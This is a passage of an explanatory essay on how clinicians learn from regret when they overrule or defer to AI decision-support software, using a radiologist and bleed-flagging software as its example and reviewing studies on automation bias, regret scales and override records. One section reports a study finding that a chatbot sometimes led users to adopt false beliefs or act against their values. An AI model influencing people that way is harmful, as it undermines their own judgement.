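| **The miss alone** | 4 to 1 |
| **The miss and 3 uneventful dismissals** | 2.4 to 1 |
| **The miss and 8 uneventful dismissals** | 1 to 1 |
| **The miss and 20 uneventful dismissals** | 1 to 8 |

She will remember the man but probably not the eight patients who stayed well, so if she judges herself from memory, she will probably think she is a worse reader than she is. Even at the 5% rate, a radiologist who dismisses 50 flags has a 92% chance of missing at least one bleed.

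The calculation assumes that she hears about every miss. If half of the missed bleeds clear up unnoticed, an uneventful dismissal is weaker evidence, and about 17 of them offset one miss she hears about.

A practitioner can learn how she went wrong even from a single case. If she had the scan open for four seconds, she doesn't need statistics to know that she should have looked longer. She may also learn from the scan what a faint bleed looks like, though she could learn that from a colleague's missed bleed without having anything to regret.

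She could also estimate her error rate without sending anyone home. If she wrote down her own reading of each flagged scan and then acted on every flag, the follow-up scans would show how many bleeds she would have missed.

### Seeing only some of the machine's results

Professionals can keep misjudging a machine even if they remember everything they see. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine and decides, for example, whether to biopsy a patient. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, and she finds out whether it was right only if she orders the biopsy.

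Suppose the radiologist can't tell whether she has the original software, which catches 90% of bleeds and clears 90% of clean scans, or a worse version, which catches 70% and clears 80%. She has the original, and for now she acts on every scan it flags and no others. The table shows the results over 1,000 scans and how much each should change her odds that she has the original.

| What the software does | Number of scans | Each one multiplies the odds by | Does she find out? |
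|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags a bleed** | 90 | 1.29 | Yes |
| **Flags a clean scan** | 90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| **Passes a clean scan** | 810 | 1.13 | No |
| **Misses a bleed** | 10 | 0.33 | No |

She sees as many false alarms as real bleeds, and one of each multiplies the odds that she has the better software by 0.64. Her trust in the software therefore falls, even though she does have the better one. The 810 correct all-clears would more than restore her trust, but she never checks them.

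Eventually she trusts the software so little that she goes back to her own reading. She then acts whenever she sees blood, even if the software has cleared the scan, so she finds out about some of the scans it was right to clear. On these figures, her trust rises until she follows the software again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the person and the condition is rare enough, the person's belief wavers forever.

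If the machine is worse than the practitioner and the condition is common enough, she may instead become permanently convinced that the machine is better, because most of its flags turn out to be right and she never checks the patients it clears. With the worse version of the software, this could happen only if more than about 44% of scans showed a bleed.

In this model, a person can keep overruling a better machine without disliking machines. The model fits biopsies better than brain bleeds, because some patients with a missed bleed come back. But hearing about these patients could skew the radiologist's view of the software even further, because she would learn of some of its 10 misses and still hear nothing about its 810 correct all-clears.

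Better feedback might not be enough to teach a practitioner who just copies the software's answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that a more reliable assistant may not teach better, even when a correct explanation follows every answer. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for clinical decisions.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians can also go on trusting a machine even when they see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

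The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In another, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
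|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug: share treated** | 89% | 56% | |
| **Effective drug: rating** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug: share treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug: rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

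The physicians were partly responsible for how little they learned. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. The physicians gave the effective drug to all but about 3 of the 30 highly sensitive patients, so they had almost no untreated patients for comparison.

Keeping some trust in the labels may also have been reasonable. With the effective drug, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. In groups that size, chance alone would make the recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A physician who expected the AI to be right could fairly think that such a small sample didn't prove it wrong. The high ratings for the useless drug are harder to excuse, because patients recovered just as often without it.

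Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real practice. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except their labels and weren't told whether the AI had been tested. But the task shows a limit to what practitioners can learn from regret. When a patient labeled highly sensitive failed to recover, that didn't prove the label wrong, because the drug was never certain to work. No single case gave them reason for regret, and only a comparison of recovery rates would have revealed the problem.

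### Losing trust after seeing a machine err

Older experiments suggest that people give up on machines too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014) reported five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had left each US state. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person, who in most of the studies was the participant.

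The model made better forecasts than people in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. In three of the four studies that tested this, this held even for participants who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it every time, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one study.

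More recent studies have often found the opposite problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians. Their treatment decisions were right 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, significantly less often than when they worked alone. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy to 55%, but clinicians then left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated.

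*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes mixed results from other experiments. In some, people relied on a machine more when it was right. In others, they followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they did well, or misjudged both the machine's accuracy and their own.

Some of the difference may come from whether people could see the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw each forecast next to the correct answer, while Vinas and colleagues' physicians never saw a label proved wrong. Consistent errors are also easier to learn. If the software always flags the same streak beside a metal implant, a radiologist can learn when to ignore it, but not if its false alarms seem random. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

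When she follows the software's wrong all-clear and the man comes back with a bleed, she sees the error very clearly. That one miss makes it three times as likely that she has the worse version of the software. Four or five bleeds caught by the software would offset the miss, but she may give it little credit for bleeds she saw herself. People who imagined following wrong advice were likewise reluctant to use the same adviser again.

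She regrets both dismissing the flag, which seems a reason to trust the software more, and accepting the all-clear, which seems a reason to trust it less. If she goes by whichever case is more recent or more painful, her trust will change even though the software works as well as it did before.

### Too much regret

A radiologist can learn the right lesson from the dismissed flag and then go too far. The right lesson is to act on the software's flags as well as on blood she sees herself, which reduces the harm per 1,000 scans from 245 units to 151. But suppose the memory of the man makes her so cautious that she starts to see blood in faint streaks. On her own, she now catches 90% of bleeds instead of 80%, but clears only 80% of clean scans instead of 95%. With the software's flags included, missed bleeds fall from 2 to 1 and false alarms rise from 131 to 252, so the total harm is 262 units,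 more than when she ignored the software.

Some of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues seem to have overcorrected in a similar way by detaining more low-risk defendants after a violent crime by someone on bail.

Studies cited by Zeelenberg and Pieters also link regret to lower well-being and to rumination, which means going over the same thoughts repeatedly. Landman and colleagues found that people who thought about missed opportunities were more depressed and anxious, but also more likely to imagine changes in their lives.

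A regret may hurt less when people can still do something about it. Wrosch and Heckhausen asked adults about activities they regretted not pursuing. Young adults who thought they had been in control tended to try to change things, and they ruminated less. Older adults who thought they had been in control felt more intense regret. These regrets were about people's own lives, not patients, but a radiologist might likewise find a miss easier to bear if it gives her something to change. If she decided well and the patient was unlucky, she may have nothing to change, and a colleague who tells her to learn from it could make her feel worse.

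In 2000, the physician Albert Wu called doctors who are distressed by their own errors "second victims", the patient being the first. He wanted hospitals to support them. In 2019, a group of patient advocates asked the profession to abandon the term, arguing that it makes harm to patients sound like bad luck and obscures who was responsible.

The objection is strongest when the doctor was at fault, as the radiologist was if the chance of a bleed was 17%. But a hospital can help her sleep and work again without calling her a victim. It can also be honest with her about what she did wrong, and it need not wait until she feels better, because the man is owed an explanation and she has other patients' scans to read.

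## Can regret be measured and put to use in practice?

A hospital that wants to support the radiologist after a missed bleed, or learn from it, could ask her how much she regrets dismissing the flag. Psychologists have questionnaires for this, and one research group turns people's regret ratings into an action threshold. Nobody designed these tools for professionals who overrule machines, and most of the tests described here used patients, students or written cases.

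### What the questionnaires measure

The Decision Regret Scale is the most widely used questionnaire about regret over healthcare decisions, according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested the scale on four groups of patients who had made different decisions in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*.

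*Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* explains the scoring. Researchers reverse the answers to the second and fourth statements so that a higher number always means more regret. They then subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25, and average the results to get a score from 0 to 100. Some researchers call a score above 25 high.

The table shows how the radiologist might answer in the scanner-fault case, where she was right to dismiss the flag but the man had a bleed anyway. Some statements are shortened.

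| Statement | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **It was the right decision** | Strongly agree | 0 |
| **I regret the choice** | Agree | 75 |
| **I would choose the same again** | Agree | 25 |
| **The choice did me a lot of harm** | Disagree | 25 |
| **The decision was wise** | Agree | 25 |

Her average is 30, which counts as high regret, although she thinks she decided well and would do the same again. Half of her points come from the second statement, and she may agree with it only because the man was hurt. A hospital that saw only the average could easily conclude that she thinks she made a mistake.

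The fourth statement makes sense for a patient who chose her own treatment, but the radiologist's choice harmed someone else. If the hospital changed "me" to "the patient" and the radiologist strongly agreed, her score would rise from 30 to 45. The scale also measures little about how people decided. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who made decisions for intensive-care patients, notes that the scale focuses on the option and the outcome. A radiologist who dismissed a flag without opening the image, and was lucky, might score close to 0.

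PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* recommends the scale only for a single, distinct decision, and calls a diagnostic work-up a poor fit. The scale would therefore be better suited to measuring regret about dismissing one flag from the machine than about a year of dismissing them.

A simpler method is to ask people how much regret they feel, but they may not use the word as researchers do. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, asked 333 Italian students to imagine missing an important work meeting, either through their own decision or through events they couldn't control. Some students answered direct questions on a scale from 1 to 7. When events were the cause, those asked about regret averaged 5.14 and those asked about disappointment averaged 4.54. By the researchers' definitions, disappointment should have been stronger.

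Other students answered the Regret and Disappointment Scale, which never uses either word. It has seven items:

- One item measures how sorry people are about what happened, and another, about being satisfied with it, helps to catch careless answers.
- The Regret Index averages two items: wishing one had chosen differently and feeling responsible.
- The Disappointment Index averages two more: wishing that events beyond one's control had gone differently and thinking that they caused the outcome.
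- In the last item, people say whether a different choice or a different course of events would have made things go better.

Scores on both indexes differed between the two situations. The Regret Index averaged 5.39 when the student's decision was to blame and 2.90 when events were to blame. The Disappointment Index averaged 3.52 when the decision was to blame and 5.76 when events were. The study's design partly explains these differences, because the stories differed in who was responsible and the scale measures who people think was responsible.

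*The Regret Elements Scale* objects that only two of the seven items are specific to regret. Both concern what people think, and the radiologist could agree with both without feeling much pain. The paper's own scale measures the feeling and the thought separately.

Counting responsibility as part of regret can also distort comparisons between wrong overrides and wrong deference. Suppose the radiologist wishes just as strongly after either error that she had chosen differently, but feels less responsible when she followed the software. Her Regret Index would be lower after wrong deference even if both errors hurt equally. Stachowicz and Idzikowska's regret score has the same problem because it combined the same two ratings. A study of the two errors should report the wish to have chosen differently, the feeling of responsibility and the pain separately.

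### Turning regret into an action threshold

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, use regret to work out when a doctor should treat. The doctor rates from 0 to 100 how much she would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed (regret of omission), and how much she would regret giving an unnecessary one (regret of commission). The action threshold is then

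1 ÷ (1 + regret of omission ÷ regret of commission)

In one example, a doctor rates her regret at 60 for failing to treat a patient who has the disease and 30 for treating one who doesn't. The first error is twice as bad to her, so she should treat if the chance of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%.

Using ratings of regret in place of harms is new, but the formula is otherwise the ordinary one for an action threshold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues prove that ranking policies by expected regret gives the same result as decision curve analysis, an existing method that ranks them by benefit minus harm.

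They make one mistake, writing that a doctor with no regret over unnecessary treatment would have a threshold of 100%. As that regret shrinks, the formula gives a threshold approaching 0%, which makes sense because a doctor without that regret has no reason to withhold treatment.

Suppose the radiologist rates her regret at 80 for missing a bleed and 20 for keeping a healthy patient in overnight. By those ratings, her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. But if she also says a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold should be 9%. The man's 17% chance of a bleed falls between the two, so she should keep him in according to her stated values but send him home according to her regret ratings.

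The conflict would affect many other patients. If the radiologist and the software disagree about a scan, the chance of a bleed is 16% or 17%, so she should act if either of them finds a bleed when her threshold is 9%, but only if both do when it is 20%. The table compares these policies and the two extreme policies that decision curve analysis uses for comparison, over 1,000 scans at the original rates.

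| Policy | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | Total cost if a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act if either finds a bleed** | 2 | 131 | 151 | 139 |
| **Act only if both find a bleed** | 28 | 5 | 285 | 117 |
| **Keep everyone in** | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| **Send everyone home** | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

If she followed her regret ratings, 26 more people with a bleed would go home, and the total harm, measured by her own stated values, would nearly double.

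The ratings can't show which of her two answers is wrong. She may never have thought hard about the ten-to-one ratio, or she may have rated a false alarm at 20 because she dreads a consultant's remarks about wasted beds. She may also have found the scale awkward. To match that ratio, she would have to rate a false alarm at 8, and many people would consider 20 low enough already. Small changes at the low end of the scale matter a lot. A rating of 10 instead of 20 would lower her threshold from 20% to 11%.

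Since the man bears most of the harm from a missed bleed, the method seems more useful for exposing the conflict than for setting the threshold. A department could ask each radiologist for the two ratings and a harm ratio, then discuss any answers that don't match.

### Does the method predict what people choose?

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the method on 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. Each read six cases that varied in how much good and harm the treatment would do. Three were about a possible clot in the lung and three about leukaemia that might return. They rated their regret and said whether they would treat.

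The researchers then checked which threshold best matched the physicians' decisions. A threshold based on the treatment's benefits and harms, as stated in the case, matched 68% of them. One based on the physician's own regret ratings matched 76% (calculated from the published counts). Chance could explain that gap (p = .056). A threshold combining the two matched 85%, significantly more than either alone, though it drew on more information.

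The counts also imply that the threshold based on benefits and harms favoured treatment in all six cases. Yet 33 of the 41 declined to treat the leukaemia patient for whom treatment offered the least benefit relative to its harm. Their regret ratings help explain why, but don't show that declining was right.

In the standard case of a possible lung clot, the typical physician would have regretted failing to treat about three times as much as treating unnecessarily, which gives a threshold of 24%. But physicians' answers gave thresholds that ranged from 2% to 57% for the same patient. If radiologists differ as much, two of them could agree on the man's chance of a bleed and still make opposite decisions.

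The same group has also tested the method on people facing a real choice. In *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life* (Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 2016), 178 terminally ill patients were choosing between hospice care and further treatment of their disease. They rated how much they would regret each possible mistake. The researchers used these ratings to set a threshold, then compared it with each patient's estimated chance of dying to produce a recommendation. Patients agreed with the recommendation in 151 cases (85%), and it matched their actual choice in 128 (72%).

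An earlier conference report by Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2015) was less encouraging about what patients later did. Right after the interview, 111 of 134 patients (83%) agreed with the recommendation. A month later, the team contacted 111 patients, and only 59 of them (53%) had chosen the recommended care.

Patients would probably agree with a recommendation based on ratings they had just given, so their later choices are the better test. But the abstract of the 2016 paper describes no comparison group of patients who decided without the interview, so even those choices can't show that the interview improved anyone's decision, despite the paper's title.

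### What studies of physicians' regret show

*Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians* (Djulbegovic, Beckstead and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 221 physicians and trainees, 15 of them in radiology. It found no significant relationship between regret and accuracy on a set of logic problems, so it gives hospitals no evidence that a doctor's regret shows how well she reasons. Respondents who found it hard to choose among many options reported much more regret, with a correlation of 0.67. Those content with a "good enough" option reported slightly less regret, as did those who said they based their beliefs on evidence.

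The researchers suggest that promoting evidence-based reasoning may reduce regret, but a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. Reducing regret also isn't always desirable. For example, the radiologist who dismissed a flag at 17% could regret the decision less by forgetting about the man.

Other studies use the Regret Intensity Scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed for healthcare professionals. It covers feelings, physical reactions and thoughts, so it would probably suit the radiologist better than a scale designed for patients. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* (Saposnik, Bueno-Gil and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research. In one study of 460 Swiss doctors and nurses, those who felt more intense regret about their most important case of the past five years reported worse insomnia and took more sleeping pills. In another study, with 775 participants,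 those with more intense regret reported worse health, and the nurses among them took more sick leave.

These links could run either way, since someone who can't sleep has more time to go over an old case. A study that followed 151 newly qualified professionals found that intense regret led to worse sleep that week and the next, and that poor sleep also led to more regret. Fewer than a third of the people invited to the two Swiss studies replied, and those troubled by a case may have been either more or less likely than others to take part.

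Saposnik and colleagues also describe a US survey of 871 physicians about mammograms. The physicians said that when they decided whether to recommend screening, the prospect of regretting a missed cancer motivated them more than concern about screening's hazards did. Many radiologists may likewise dread a missed bleed more than a false alarm, but the survey doesn't show whether a software flag would change that.

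### Regret in conversations with a chatbot

Researchers can also look for regret in what people write, without giving them a questionnaire. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often it led people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

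People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers looked for remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, then come back to say they regretted it immediately and that it hadn't sounded like them. The researchers treated such regret as one sign that a person had followed the chatbot against their own judgement.

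A language model classified the 1.5 million conversations and found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of them, or about 270. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because many people who regret following the chatbot never return to tell it.

People can also be wrong without regretting anything. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them. Most of these users still held the belief. A hospital should likewise be careful about taking a radiologist's lack of regret as a sign that her overrides are sound.

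Expressed regret probably also depends on luck. Someone whose partner blocked them after a message is more likely to ask whether it sounded like them than someone whose message led to a reconciliation. Since the study covered only harm from relying on the chatbot, it can't show how often people ignored good advice and regretted it. The method could still work in a hospital if radiologists wrote comments about cases when the results came in, but researchers would have to look for regret after overruling correct advice as well as after following wrong advice.

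### A record of overrides

Neither a questionnaire nor a comment shows whether the radiologist decided well. To judge that, the hospital would need to know what she thought before anyone knew the result. The table shows how the hospital could record this, using the scanner-fault case.

| Step | Her entry | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own reading, before she sees the software's** | Artefact, 2% chance of a bleed | In experiments |
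| **The software's result, her decision and her reason** | Flagged; dismissed; same line on every scan since midnight | Yes, for drug alerts, often with poor results |
| **What happened to the patient** | Bleed found the next afternoon | Partly; automatic links are a proposal |
| **Decision-theoretic regret** | 50 points, none of it avoidable | No, a proposal |
| **Felt regret** | Wishes she had acted: 6 out of 7 | Questionnaires exist; adding them is a proposal |
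| **Review of many cases** | 50 dismissed flags | Yes, for drug alerts |

Prescribing systems have for years prompted doctors to give a reason when they override a drug warning, but the answers are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%. They typed their own reason in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

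Doctors may give better reasons for overriding a warning when they see fewer warnings. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times and wrote 98 comments. Some wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which is the kind of private information that can justify an override.

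*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a blueprint, proposes that software should let clinicians accept, modify or reject each recommendation, record what they did instead, and add the patient's outcome later. This record starts from the clinician's response to the recommendation. The radiologist's would also need the reading she made before seeing it, or a reviewer couldn't distinguish deference from agreement. Even that record would be incomplete. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, listened to 25 physicians think aloud about patients with sepsis and found that information from AI could affect their reasoning in other ways, such as by making them consider alternatives.

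Once the result is known, the hospital can calculate decision-theoretic regret both from the outcome and from the chance of a bleed given the evidence at the time. The table uses the man's scores from earlier (50 points lost for a missed bleed, 3 for a false alarm).

| Regret, in points | Scanner fault (2.3% chance) | No scanner fault (17% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| **After the bleed came to light** | 50 | 50 |
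| **Expected, if she dismissed the flag** | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| **Expected, if she acted on it** | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| **Avoidable at the time** | 0 | 6.2 |

The last row shows whether the decision was bad or only unlucky. If she feels terrible but could have avoided nothing, she needs support and shouldn't change her habits. If she feels fine but could have avoided 6 points, she needs to be told. No study described here has tested whether acting on such comparisons helps doctors or their patients.

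The hospital should also record when it asks about felt regret, and perhaps ask again later, because *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* cites studies in which regret grew over time.

Because one miss proves so little, the final step is to review many cases. Suppose again that either 5% or 20% of the flags the radiologist dismisses mark a real bleed. Among 50 dismissed flags with known results, there would be six or more bleeds about 4% of the time if the rate were 5%, and 95% of the time if it were 20%. At the invented rates, she would dismiss 50 flags in roughly 480 scans, so the review would be practical if the hospital could find out what happened to those patients.

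Reviewers have already judged large numbers of drug-warning overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that they judged 158 of 496 inappropriate. These judgements were about the prescriptions and don't show how many patients were harmed.

### Would the record do more harm than good?

Reviewers who know that a patient was harmed will probably judge the override too harshly. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a safeguard from an audit of clinical AI systems, in which reviewers see only the evidence available at the time of each decision and rate several possible continuations without knowing which is which. A hospital could do the same with the radiologist's first reading and the flag, and mix in cases that ended well so that reviewers can't guess the outcome. It would also have to lock her entries, or she could change her 2% to 10% after learning of the bleed.

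*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the evidence at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, so doctors can review a missed diagnosis step by step. Its evaluation used past cases, and nobody has yet shown that such records help patients.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. No study described here looked at how courts treat override records, so what follows is argument. If the radiologist writes that she saw blood but followed the software, the man's lawyer could use that against her. But a dated first reading could protect her, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. An entry about her regret seems riskier, because a jury could mistake sorrow over the man's injury for an admission of fault. Keeping such entries out of his medical notes would be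 safer, though local law determines whether a court could still demand them.

Doctors who are afraid of the record may write whatever sounds safest, or avoid overruling the software at all. If the hospital demands a reason only when doctors overrule the software, it makes deferring easier and adds to the pressure to defer that they may already feel. It should ask for the same short entry when they follow the software against their own reading. Doctors who agree with the software could skip the entry, since their first reading already shows that they agreed.

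Missing outcomes could make the record misleading even if everyone filled it in honestly. Suppose the hospital counts a dismissal as correct unless the patient comes back, and finds that 5% of dismissed flags marked a real bleed. If the hospital learns of only half of the missed bleeds, the true rate is 10%, above the 9% action threshold. The hospital would then be telling its radiologists to keep dismissing flags they should act on. It could correct for this by contacting a random sample of the patients it sent home, or by asking a second radiologist to reread a sample of the scans.

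Managers might also use the record to monitor doctors, for example by ranking radiologists by how often they override the software. But in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. The reviewers in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* judged 300 overrides without knowing how often each doctor overrode the warnings. Two of them agreed closely, with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

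A hospital could at first show each radiologist her own results and show managers only the department's. It couldn't promise to keep individual results private in every case, because someone has to stop a radiologist who keeps dismissing flags that mark real bleeds. Before the first entry, it should tell staff who will see the record and what would lead the hospital to act on it.
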